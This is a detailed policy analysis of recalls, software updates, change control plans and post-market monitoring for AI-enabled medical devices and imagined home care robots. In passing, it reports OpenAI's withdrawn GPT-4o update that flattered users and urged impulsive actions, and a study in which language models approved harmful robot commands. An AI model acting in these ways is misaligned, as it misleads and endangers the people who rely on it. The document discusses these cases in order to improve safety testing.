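*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within 12 months of the device's authorization.

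Lee and colleagues describe this as roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k), the route that relies on similarity to an existing product. They cite *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which studied 28,246 such devices cleared from 2008 to 2017. Differences in follow-up time and counting weaken the comparison. Dubin and colleagues followed every device for at least two years and some for 12, whereas many of the AI-enabled devices were too new to have had a late recall, which alone would make early recalls a larger share of the total. Lee and colleagues also counted each recall number separately for each device, while Dubin and colleagues counted recalls of a device on the same date as one.

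Lee and colleagues put the chance that an AI-enabled device will be recalled in its first year at 3.4%, rising to 8.2% within five years. The 43% figure doesn't measure this chance. Overall, 6.3% of the AI-enabled devices had a recall, compared with 10.7% of the 510(k) devices in the older study and about 16% of those used in radiology, where AI is most common. The AI-enabled devices' shorter follow-up probably explains part of this difference too. The evidence suggests that problems with AI-enabled devices tend to appear early, but it doesn't show that these devices are recalled unusually often. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

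The study's most important limitation for care robots is that it excluded software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. If a company noticed that its program was missing tumours and fixed the problem in a routine update, the study would not have counted the fix as a recall.

Ren and colleagues found a pattern that could reflect such unlabelled fixes. Among the AI-enabled devices they studied, 12.1% of those combining software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software products. We would expect some difference, because hardware can break in ways that software can't. But stand-alone software is also the easiest to fix without telling anyone. Separating these explanations would require a record of ordinary updates, which isn't public.

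### The Abbott pacemaker correction

In 2017, Abbott changed the software of pacemakers already inside patients, although the FDA's rules are often said to assume that a device stays the same after sale. Researchers had found that a nearby attacker could send the pacemakers unauthorized commands or drain their batteries. Abbott announced a voluntary recall of about 465,000 of them (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). The correction was new firmware, the software built into the device, so patients did not need their pacemakers removed.

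Patients had to visit a clinic for this pacemaker update, where installation took about three minutes, according to the American Hospital Association (2017), so it was not an over-the-air update in the usual sense. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) that the update could make a pacemaker lose its settings or stop working completely. For patients whose hearts depended on the pacemaker, CISA recommended considering doing the update at a facility that could provide temporary pacing and replace the device if the update failed.

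Doctors therefore had to weigh an unlikely attack, which would have required a highly skilled person near the patient, against an unlikely failure of the fix. A security engineer quoted in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* said doctors were facing such a decision for the first time. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients got the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

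Device law can handle changes to a product in use, so it does not strictly assume that products are fixed. Its definition of a correction includes modification, the FDA approved the pacemaker firmware, and CISA published the new version number for each family of pacemakers. But this was a single update with a narrow purpose, and a clinician could decide whether each patient should have it. The robot's owner gets 26 updates a year, and nobody in the home is qualified to judge any of them. The recall rules still depend on a weaker assumption, that changes are few enough for people to examine, and care robots would break it.

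### Cars recalled by remote update

Road vehicles provide better evidence about fast corrections, because recalls by remote update are now routine. In December 2023, Tesla began updating about two million cars that had Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, considered Autopilot's existing controls insufficient to prevent misuse. According to Teslarati, the update could suspend drivers from using the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

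Tesla started the update about two months before letters to owners began going out on 10 February 2024. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had corrected 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%. By contrast, Abbott declined to tell Fox Business how many patients had received its pacemaker update.

However, an update can be installed without fixing the problem. In April 2024, four months after Tesla began rolling out its Autopilot update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists its concerns as misuse, confusion about which mode the car is in, and use in places for which Tesla did not design Autopilot. These concerns all involve how people use the software, which a completion rate cannot measure.

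The correction came more than two years after NHTSA opened its original Autopilot investigation in August 2021. Remote updates shorten the time between deciding to fix a problem and fixing it, but they don't speed up the decision.

Waymo's driverless taxis are an even closer parallel to a care robot, because no driver is there to compensate for a bad update. In November 2025, Waymo completed a software recall to stop its cars committing violations around school buses. CBT News reported in November 2026 that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into that correction a year later, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after the recall was complete. The correction may never have worked properly, or a later update may have undone it. To find out, investigators would need to know which software version was running in each incident.

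An FDA effectiveness check might have missed this problem. It confirms that customers received a notice and acted on it, so a fleet would pass if every vehicle had the new software. The maker of a care robot should also have to show that the fault became less frequent, using logs from before and after the correction.

Car makers also correct faults without a recall. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets people move a car by phone, usually in a car park. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that Tesla issued no recall but sent six software updates, which NHTSA judged adequate. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the incidents caused only minor property damage, and the agency had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries.

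That seems reasonable for scratched bumpers. The public knows about the six updates because NHTSA was already investigating. Without an investigation, the updates might have looked like ordinary improvements. A robot that bumps into furniture could justify similar treatment, but the same bump could knock over a frail person, so the maker should not judge the risk by the damage so far.

### What a remote correction gains

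Sending a correction over the air is faster than recalling the robot. If a care robot's arm lets go too early, each day of delay gives its owner another eight chances to fall. A letter asking owners to return the robot would take days to arrive, and many would keep using the robot because they need help getting up.

Remote correction also reaches people who ignore letters, have moved house or bought the robot second-hand. Each robot can report its software version afterwards, so the maker can check the whole fleet for little more than the cost of checking 2% of it. Robots without an internet connection will be missing from these reports, so the maker should treat each of them as uncorrected and phone the household.

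Software can sometimes also correct a mechanical or electrical fault. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because they could lose power steering assistance. According to Quartz (2026), Tesla's remote update addressed voltage irregularities and stress on circuit board components. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026.

A remote correction can also be a rollback, in which the maker returns the robots to an earlier version. When a new model is clearly worse but nobody knows why, a rollback can stop the harm while engineers look for the cause. A robot can also keep the previous version in memory and return to it automatically if the new one fails its start-up tests. It should not do this while holding someone, because even a brief restart could cause a fall.

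A rollback helps only if the earlier version is still available and was safe. The fault may be older than the maker thinks, or the earlier version may have a security hole that the update closed. Rollbacks also complicate the records, because a robot may run version 14, then 15, then 14 again. Analysts who assume that a higher version number means a later date would assign some falls to the wrong version.

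### What a remote correction can put at risk

Fast over-the-air updates make it easier for a maker to hide a fault. It could notice that its robots sometimes fail to call for help, fix this in the next update and describe the release as "performance improvements". If it did not report the correction, FDA rules would still require it to keep an internal record of the correction and its reasons for not reporting it. It would have to keep this record for two years beyond the device's expected life and let FDA staff inspect it (eCFR). However, an inspector would have to ask for the record, and the public would not see it.

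The internal record must describe the problem and the correction, but the rule does not require the maker to keep a working copy of the replaced software, which investigators would need to test the faulty model. The maker should have to archive the old version, with its settings and test results, before correcting it. This need not delay an urgent fix, because the maker can save one copy while the update goes out.

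Investigations are also slow compared with updates. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its 2022 investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. An equally long investigation of the imagined robot would span about 100 versions.

A correction can also introduce a new fault into every home at once. Manufacturing defects are often confined to particular batches, but every robot that takes an update gets the same error. If 10,000 robots each help their owners stand eight times a day, a new fault that makes the arm let go too early once in 10,000 stands would cause about eight failures on the first day. If the maker sent the update to only 100 robots at first, it would expect about one failure every 12 days. Starting with a small group protects most owners, although the maker might see nothing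 wrong before sending the update to everyone else.

An urgent correction cannot wait that long, because the delay would leave most owners with a fault already known to be dangerous. The best urgent correction is therefore usually a modest one, such as lowering the arm's speed or returning to a well-tested version. These changes are less likely to cause unexpected problems than a newly trained model, which the maker can release after testing it.

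The risk most specific to care robots is that a correction takes away help. If the maker discovers that the robot sometimes lets go too early, it might switch off the steadying function overnight. That removes the hazard the maker found, but an owner who has relied on the robot for a year may get up at 3 a.m., reach for the arm and find that it doesn't respond. If the owner then falls, the fall would not be counted among falls during assisted stands, because the robot did not assist.

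A Tesla driver who loses the steering feature can still steer, but someone who needs a robot's help to stand can't do without it, and may also have lost strength while using it. The FDA's procedure already tells companies to consider the "continued availability of essential products" when they plan a recall. For a care robot, that should mean warning the owner and a carer before switching anything off, unless leaving it on for another day is more dangerous. If tests show that it is safe, the maker could also leave a simpler function running, such as locking the robot in place as a handrail. Families who live far away would need help finding someone to visit.

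### When an update should count as a recall

The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) treats a change to a device as a recall if it corrects a violation of the law, including the device's failure to perform as the company said it would. A change that improves a device with no violation is an "enhancement", and the company does not have to report it.

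One example is a blood test that its maker says detects 95% of cases. If the real figure drops to 90%, restoring it to 95% is generally a recall. If the test works as promised, raising the figure to 98% is an enhancement. For an infusion pump, larger text that users requested is an enhancement, while new software for a display that fails to show what it should is a recall.

This distinction works well when the company has promised something measurable. But if a robot's maker promises only that it "helps you stand with confidence", it is hard to say what would violate that promise, so the company can more easily call every fix an enhancement. The FDA could address this by requiring companies to state a maximum failure rate for any function that could injure someone, such as early releases per 100,000 assisted stands.

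The guidance offers some help even without such a figure. It says that a rise in the failure rate, or a new way of failing, may suggest that a device is not performing as represented. A robot that changes every two weeks can naturally be compared with its previous version. If version 15 lets go more often than version 14, the update that fixes it should count as a recall even if the company never promised a particular rate.

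Applied to the imagined robot, the test would give results like these:

| Update | Should it count as a recall? |
|---|---|
| Adds new exercise videos | No, because it corrects nothing |
| Makes reminders larger because owners asked | No, unless people were missing medicines because they could not read them |
| Reduces slips from 3 to 2 per 10,000 stands, when the stated limit is 5 | No, because the robot already met its limit |
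| Stops the arm letting go early after logs reveal the fault | Yes, even if nobody has fallen |
| Returns every robot to the previous version after a rise in falls | Yes, even before the maker knows the cause |
| Switches off steadying because it may be unsafe | Yes, and the owner needs other help |
| Combines 20 minor improvements with a fix for missed emergency calls | Yes, because of the fix |

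Whether an update counts as a recall should depend on the evidence the maker had, not on how the release notes describe it. If engineers had seen the robot's arm let go too early, the fix is a recall even if the company calls it an improvement. Whether the FDA must review the change in advance is a separate question, because permission to make a change does not settle whether the old version was defective.

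Companies could reasonably object that this would produce too many recalls. Owners who get red warnings every month may stop reading them, and an agency that cannot close about 800 recalls a year would struggle with more. A strict rule could also tempt a company to delay fixing a small fault until a larger release. These are good reasons to make the lower classes of recall less burdensome, but not to skip recording them.

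The FDA could require a short public entry for every update to a robot's AI model, giving the version, the date, what changed and whether the change corrected a fault. Companies must already write an internal justification when they make a correction without reporting it, so they already do much of this work. Updates that correct a serious hazard would still go through the full recall process, with direct notice to the household and a check that the fault had become less frequent. An update to exercise videos would not require a letter to the owner or any action from them, but its entry would let an investigator rule it out as the cause of a failure.

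## Tests of AI models before and after an update

Testing each new model before its release could prevent failures that a public list of updates would only help investigate. The FDA's main policy for software that changes, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), depends on such tests because it lets a manufacturer make pre-authorized changes without a new submission. For a robot that gets a new model every two weeks, the manufacturer's own tests would largely take the place of the FDA review that other devices get.

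### What a change control plan contains

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, the FDA can accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company cannot sell a poor robot by promising a better model later. The FDA can also require notification if a changed device does not function as intended, so it could learn about a bad version before anyone is hurt.

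FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is guidance and not binding, recommends a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company plans, such as retraining a model on new data.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
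- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and in combination.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the tests should also confirm that an update has not worsened anything it was not meant to affect. The protocol should cover monitoring in real use and criteria for rolling back a version.

A plan cannot change what the device is for. In the FDA's examples, a company could retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but could not add a new kind of prediction. It could extend software that assesses skin lesions to more smartphones, but could not turn it into a product for patients. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise states that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

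For the imagined robot, retraining the model to reduce how often the arm lets go too early would probably fit, if the company had specified the data and the required result. Switching to another supplier's general AI model because it is cheaper probably would not fit, and neither would letting the robot advise its owner on doses. A promise to improve the AI every two weeks would be far too vague.

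The 2022 law does not mention De Novo, the robot's likely route to market, but the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans through that route. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the agency expected to write special controls for De Novo devices with these plans, possibly including specific requirements for the plan. Special controls apply to a whole type of device, so those written for the first robot that steadies people could set the testing rules for its competitors.

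If a new version fails its tests and the company releases it anyway, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and selling it is illegal. But the company runs the tests, judges the results and keeps the records. Although an FDA inspector can ask to see the records, nobody outside the company has to look at them before the update is released.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update, made under a plan, to Fibresolve, a product that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). The company tested the new version on patients whose data it had not used for training, and checked that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups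 of patients. This is a good design, but it suits a program that answers a single question.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, 2026). Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet.

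Some manufacturers may not need a plan, because a plan covers only changes that would otherwise require a new submission. A company that rarely changes its program may prefer to file a new submission each time it does. Ardic and Dinc (2026) note in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* that evidence about a locked model is easier to interpret, but that controlled updates may be necessary to maintain performance as patients and equipment change.

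Only part of what the plans contain is public. About 83% of the 43 plans disclosed a testing protocol, and 74% disclosed how users would hear about changes. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used a message on the device's own interface and 30% used direct correspondence. If a care robot were updated 26 times a year, a family would be unlikely to reread its manual after each update.

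In the European Union, an update to a medical device's AI model may trigger a new assessment, so manufacturers often sell models that do not change. A proposed reform would introduce change control plans, but according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, they would cover only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. The same limit would be difficult for a robot maker that buys its general AI model, because the maker cannot know what next year's model will do differently.

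### How small losses add up

A plan also has to specify what to compare each new version with. Comparing it with the version it replaces can miss a gradual decline, as it can in a study that the FDA orders. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which a new drug only has to be not much worse than an existing one.

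Their rule for an acceptable update has two conditions:

score of new version ≥ score of reference − margin, on every measure

score of new version > score of reference, on at least one measure

The margin is the largest loss the tester will accept. Suppose the imagined robot recognizes 95% of its owner's calls for help, and the margin is half a percentage point. Each update makes the robot's conversation slightly more pleasant but lowers its recognition of calls for help by half a point. Every version passes when the maker compares it with the one before, but after 26 updates the robot recognizes only 82% of calls. If the maker compared every version with the first, it would reject any that recognized less than 94.5%.

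Chance makes the problem worse, because no test measures a model perfectly. If a maker proposes 26 bad updates in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 74% chance that at least one passes. If the maker compares each version with its predecessor, the bad version then becomes the standard for judging the next one.

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies. Bio-creep regularly occurred under the simple policies, which compared each new version with either the original or the latest approved version at a fixed level of statistical significance. Two stricter policies controlled it by limiting errors over the whole series of tests instead of in each test, and they did not substantially reduce the chance of approving good updates.

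Comparing each version only with the original can also miss a decline. If version 20 is far better than version 1, version 21 could lose the entire improvement and still pass. A maker should therefore compare each version with both the original and its predecessor, much as the Fibresolve plan did.

When one company's device serves as the benchmark for another's, the U.S. Code already fixes that benchmark as the version that the FDA reviewed, even if the maker later changed the device under a plan. Errors in one company's updates therefore do not automatically lower the standard for its competitors.

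Comparing updates with a fixed reference becomes harder when the robot's users change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier protections against bio-creep assume data from an unchanging population. If the robot's owners grow frailer, a score from five years ago is no longer a fair comparison. The maker can solve this by running the original version on the new test cases, but only if it has kept a working copy.

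### AEGIS, a trial of automatic checks

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to check each retrained model against a fixed reference. They tested it on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and on models that outline brain tumours in scans. The system decides separately whether a new model is good enough to release and whether the model already in use is still safe.

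The original sepsis model detected 72.3% of cases. After the researchers retrained it on contaminated data, it detected 70.2%. The system rejects any model that detects less than 65% and sends any other model below 66% for clinical review. The retrained model was above both levels, so a check against them alone would have approved it. But the system also permits a loss of only 1.5 percentage points from the original, and the retrained model had lost 2.1, so the system sent it for clinical review.

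The next model detected only 69.7% of cases, yet the system approved it. According to Afdideh and colleagues, comparison with the fixed reference would have sent this model for review too, but the rules they had added for the safety alarm changed the outcome. A robot maker should make sure that no other rule can override this comparison.

The last sepsis test shows the danger of relying on one overall score. After the researchers corrupted the training data, the share of cases the model detected fell from 82.4% to 42.8%. The area under the curve, a popular measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.919 to 0.912 because it measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The corrupted model still ranked them well but rarely gave a warning. In this test the model already in use was also failing, so the hospital would have had no safe version to install or return to. A robot's owner in that position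 would need help from a person.

The seventh retrained brain tumour model scored 0.742 on the fixed test set. The next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, above the minimum of 0.676, but the system rejected them all because they scored lower than the seventh. Over the same period, scores on newly arriving patients mostly rose, from 0.892 to as high as 0.931. Scores varied so much between patients that some of the small drops on the fixed test set may have been due to chance. If the drops were real, the system was protecting one group of patients by withholding improvements from another, and a fixed test cannot resolve that conflict. A maker that retrains its robot for frailer owners could face the same conflict.

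Afdideh and colleagues used old data and deliberately ordinary models, and they created most of the sepsis problems themselves. The trial therefore shows that the rules work roughly as designed, but it doesn't show how many unexpected failures they would catch in hospitals.

### Detecting a change in the users

Afdideh and colleagues also tested whether the system could detect a real difference between two hospitals. The system compared 34 measurements in a batch of patients with the same measurements in reference patients from the first hospital, and produced a drift score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the alarm threshold at 0.3 using only the first hospital's data.

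| Patients in each batch | Chance that a batch from the second hospital scored higher than one from the first | Batches from the second hospital that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 11% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

None of the batches from the first hospital set off a false alarm. With 100 patients the scores already separated the hospitals perfectly, but they were too low to reach the alarm level. If a company copied the threshold without checking it against its own batch size, even a good detector might never go off.

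The drift score measures only changes in a model's inputs. If an update makes the robot's arm let go earlier but the robot's owners stay the same, the inputs may not change, so the score may stay near zero. The method is better at detecting changes in the people who use a device, which adverse-event reports miss because they record only events.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 images of the retina to study the harder problem of detecting a change in the mix of patients when no single image looks unusual. Their best method was to train a second neural network to tell older images from newer ones. If the network does better than guessing, the patients or the equipment must have changed.

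With about 1,000 images, this method always detected simulated changes in image quality and in the share of patients with other illnesses. It detected a change in the ratio of men to women only 79% of the time, even with 30,000 training images.

How easily a change can be detected doesn't show how harmful it is. Koch and colleagues' model for diagnosing eye disease was equally sensitive in men and women, so missing the change in the mix of men and women might not have mattered much. The model was more sensitive in patients with other illnesses (82%) than in those without (58%). An alarm about an increase in patients with other illnesses would therefore have been correct, but it would not have meant that the model was missing more disease. Someone still has to check the model's answers for the new mix of users.

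### Why general AI models are harder to test

Feng and colleagues assume that a device's intended use stays the same and that its quality can be measured by its predictive accuracy. Sepsis predictions can be checked because doctors eventually know who had it. A care robot's response to "help me up" is harder to judge, because several responses may be good and the best one can depend on whether the owner has just taken a sleeping pill.

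A general AI model also has no fixed list of tasks. A maker can test 10,000 requests, but an update may change the model's response to a request outside that set. Kim and colleagues add that real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so models get little training on the situations that matter most. Test sets drawn from the same data would also include few catastrophic failures.

Kim and colleagues separate the safety of a robot's movements from the good sense of its decisions, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They also include whether people find the robot predictable. An update can improve one of these and worsen another, so no single score can show whether a new version is better. For example, a robot with a new model might start to lift half a second sooner. This may be better on average but still unbalance an owner who is used to the old timing. A laboratory test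 with volunteers who have never used the robot would not reveal the problem.

When a supplier hosts the model, the robot's manufacturer may not know that the model has changed and needs testing. A change control plan is based on the assumption that the manufacturer decides when to make a change. If the supplier revises the model without warning, the robot could depart from its authorized plan even though the manufacturer has changed nothing.

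According to the Congressional Research Service, some people have suggested regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than like a device. This makes some sense, because nobody tests a nurse on every possible request. Nurses pass broad examinations, work under supervision and remain accountable for what they do. But unlike nurses, care robots that run on the same AI model can all change overnight when that model is updated.

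### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A general AI model can pass its tests and still be unfit for release, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

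Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it.

The company's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but did harm together. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A PCCP's impact assessment is supposed to consider the combined effects of changes, but it would have helped only if someone had thought to measure sycophancy.

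A fault like ChatGPT's could be dangerous in a care robot. An owner who wants to believe that a chest pain is indigestion, or that they can manage the stairs alone, may prefer a robot that agrees. The worse version would then score higher in a trial that measured only satisfaction.

The fault became known quickly because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and many posted examples online. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) describes software that monitors such posts continuously and limits the chance that a test raises a false alarm, however long the test runs. Owners of a robot used in a few thousand homes would write far fewer posts, especially if many of them do not use social media.

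### Laboratory tests of models that direct robots

Researchers can also test for dangerous decisions directly by giving a model tasks that a robot should refuse. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked several general language models whether various robot tasks were acceptable or feasible. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who depend on these aids have compared losing them to having a leg broken. Some models also accepted a robot brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

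The team first posted its results in June 2024, and developers have released many new models since then, so the findings cannot show whether a robot on sale now is safe. A maker can still run the commands on every new version and compare the answers with those of earlier versions.

Even a model that refuses all of these commands could make the same mistake in an ordinary home. "Put the wheelchair in the hall so nobody trips over it" is a sensible request if a carer is staying the night, but a dangerous one if the owner will be alone and need the toilet during the night. The model has to know who will be there and what the owner can do without the chair.

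The rate of harm in homes depends on several things that a test of this kind does not measure:

rate of harm = how often the situation arises × chance of a bad decision × chance that the robot carries it out × chance that nothing prevents the injury

The laboratory result is an estimate of the second term for situations the researchers chose. A model that approves half of all outrageous commands may hurt nobody if its owner never gives one, and may do much less damage than a model that misjudges one ordinary request in 10,000. A test with a few hundred commands would probably not include such a failure. A maker needs data from robots in use to estimate the other terms.

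### Pinned versions, physical limits and small first releases

A robot maker can reduce its dependence on tests in three ways. One is to pin the AI model, so that the robot keeps using one exact version until the maker chooses another. OpenAI, for example, offers developers dated versions of its models alongside ones that are updated along with ChatGPT. Pinning gives the maker time to test a new model before switching, so the other safeguards depend on it.

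A pinned model can still become less suitable as its users change, and it will not receive improvements. If the supplier retires it, the maker must change models on the supplier's schedule. A maker that holds its own copy avoids this problem but has to run and secure the model itself. The maker has to freeze the prompts and settings separately, because pinning does not cover them.

The maker should check that a hosted model has stayed the same. It could send the model the same few hundred requests every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so one different answer is weak evidence of a change. The maker would need a statistical test of whether the two sets of answers differ overall. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends tests of this general kind for monitoring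 AI in health care.

Physical limits that work independently of the AI are the best protection against failures of movement. A conventional controller could cap the arm's speed and force, and keep the gripper closed while sensors show that someone's weight is on it, whichever model gives the command to open. Engineers could test the controller thoroughly once and leave it unchanged through dozens of AI updates. If it had to block the model's commands twice as often after an update, that would also warn the maker of a problem before anyone falls.

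But Kim and colleagues point out that such controllers depend on engineers to define the unsafe states in advance and model the robot's physics accurately. A rule against letting go could trap someone whose sleeve has caught in the gripper, so the owner would need a way to open it. The limits also don't prevent bad advice or a missed call for help, and a robot can take away a wheelchair without exceeding any limit on speed or force.

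The maker can also release each update to a few robots first, so that a bad version reaches fewer people. Ardic and Dinc consider change control plans well suited to limited first deployments and checks at each site. For functions that involve touching someone, the maker could first run the new model in the background while the old one controls the arm, then examine the moments when their commands differ. This puts nobody at extra risk, but it cannot show how a person would have reacted to the new model's movements.

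A small release works only if the maker measures the right things. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users and took their approval as a good sign. The maker of a care robot should look at slips, failed calls for help and interventions by the safety controller, and, with the owners' permission, have someone review a sample of conversations. Before it has a finished model that it wants to ship, it should also decide which results will stop the release, and it can record them in the rollback criteria of its change control plan.

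## How long it takes to detect a failure when versions keep changing

Some faults get past every test before release and show up only in people's homes. To find them, analysts need enough events to distinguish a faulty version from one that had more failures by chance, and a version replaced after two weeks may not produce enough.

### Two weeks with 2,000 robots

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 2,000 of the imagined robots are in use, and a serious event, such as a fall that breaks a bone, happens once in every 10,000 robot-days (a robot-day is one robot in use for one day). Each version lasts 14 days, or 28,000 robot-days, so a normal version should have 2.8 serious events on average. If an update doubles the rate, the average rises to 5.6.

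The actual count varies by chance. The standard model for rare events that happen independently and at a steady rate is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events is μ, then:

probability of exactly k events = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

A normal version has about a 7% chance of six or more events in its two weeks, so a maker that accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm can't raise an alarm until the seventh. But a version with twice the normal rate has only a 33% chance of reaching seven in that time, so the maker would miss the doubling about two times out of three.

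That assumes the maker hears of every event. Many go unreported, and the results are much worse if the maker learns of only one in ten:

| | All events reported | One in ten reported |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports in 14 days, normal version | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Expected reports in 14 days, doubled rate | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| Reports needed for an alarm | 7 | 2 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 2.4% | 3.3% |
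| Chance of catching the doubling | 33% | 11% |
| Increase that the test would catch 80% of the time | 3.2 times | 11 times |
| Time on one version to catch a doubling 84% of the time | 50 days | 500 days |

The last row comes from a test on 100,000 robot-days, in which a normal version would average 10 events and a version with double the event rate would average 20. An alarm set at 16 events would go off for just under 5% of normal versions and 84% of those with the doubled rate. A fleet of 2,000 robots takes 50 days to accumulate 100,000 robot-days. If only one event in ten comes to light, the test would take 500 days, and by then the maker would have released about 35 more versions.

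Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on knowing the normal rate exactly and on events being independent. A heatwave can make many owners dizzy at once, and one frail owner may fall three times. Such clusters make high counts more common than the Poisson formula predicts, which leads to more false alarms.

### What a version with no events shows

Two weeks without a serious event do not prove that a version is safe. The chance of seeing no events in n robot-days is e^(−rate × n), which falls to 5% when the rate times n is about 3. If no events occur, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons when n is above 30. It is too rough for smaller groups, such as the 12 people in the ReWalk study, where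 it would give 25% instead of the exact limit of 22%.

If every event is reported, a version with no events in 28,000 robot-days has an upper limit of 1.07 events per 10,000 robot-days, almost exactly the normal rate. That would rule out a doubling, but only 6% of normal versions would have no events in that time. If only one event in ten is reported, the most likely result is no reports at all, both for a normal version (76%) and for one with double the normal rate (57%). The upper limit on the true rate is then more than ten times the normal rate, so the lack of reports is hardly evidence against a doubling.

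*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If 100 of the owners have Parkinson's disease, they contribute 1,400 robot-days per version. Even if reporting is complete and none of them has an event, their event rate could be 21 times the normal rate.

### Checking the data as they arrive

Waiting until day 14 would be foolish if seven people broke bones in the first three days, but checking every day raises the chance of a false alarm. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), testing a model daily at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if nothing changes.

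Sequential methods set their alarm levels to allow for repeated looks. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. It weighs the possibility that the rate is r times normal against the possibility that it is normal, by keeping a score:

score = events so far × ln(r) − (r − 1) × events expected so far at the normal rate

To detect a doubling of the event rate, the maker adds 0.69 to a score for each event and subtracts 1 for every event it would normally have expected by then. The maker concludes that the rate has doubled if the score rises above an upper limit, and that the rate is normal if the score falls below a lower limit.

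Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain that this test is very sensitive to the choice of r. Safety monitoring therefore often uses a variant, MaxSPRT, that scores whichever increase fits the data best:

score = events × ln(events ÷ expected events) − (events − expected events)

US health officials developed this kind of monitoring for vaccines, using weekly data from health records. For the robots on day 14, when 2.8 events are normal, MaxSPRT would need eight events instead of seven to raise an alarm, to account for the checks on the other 13 days.

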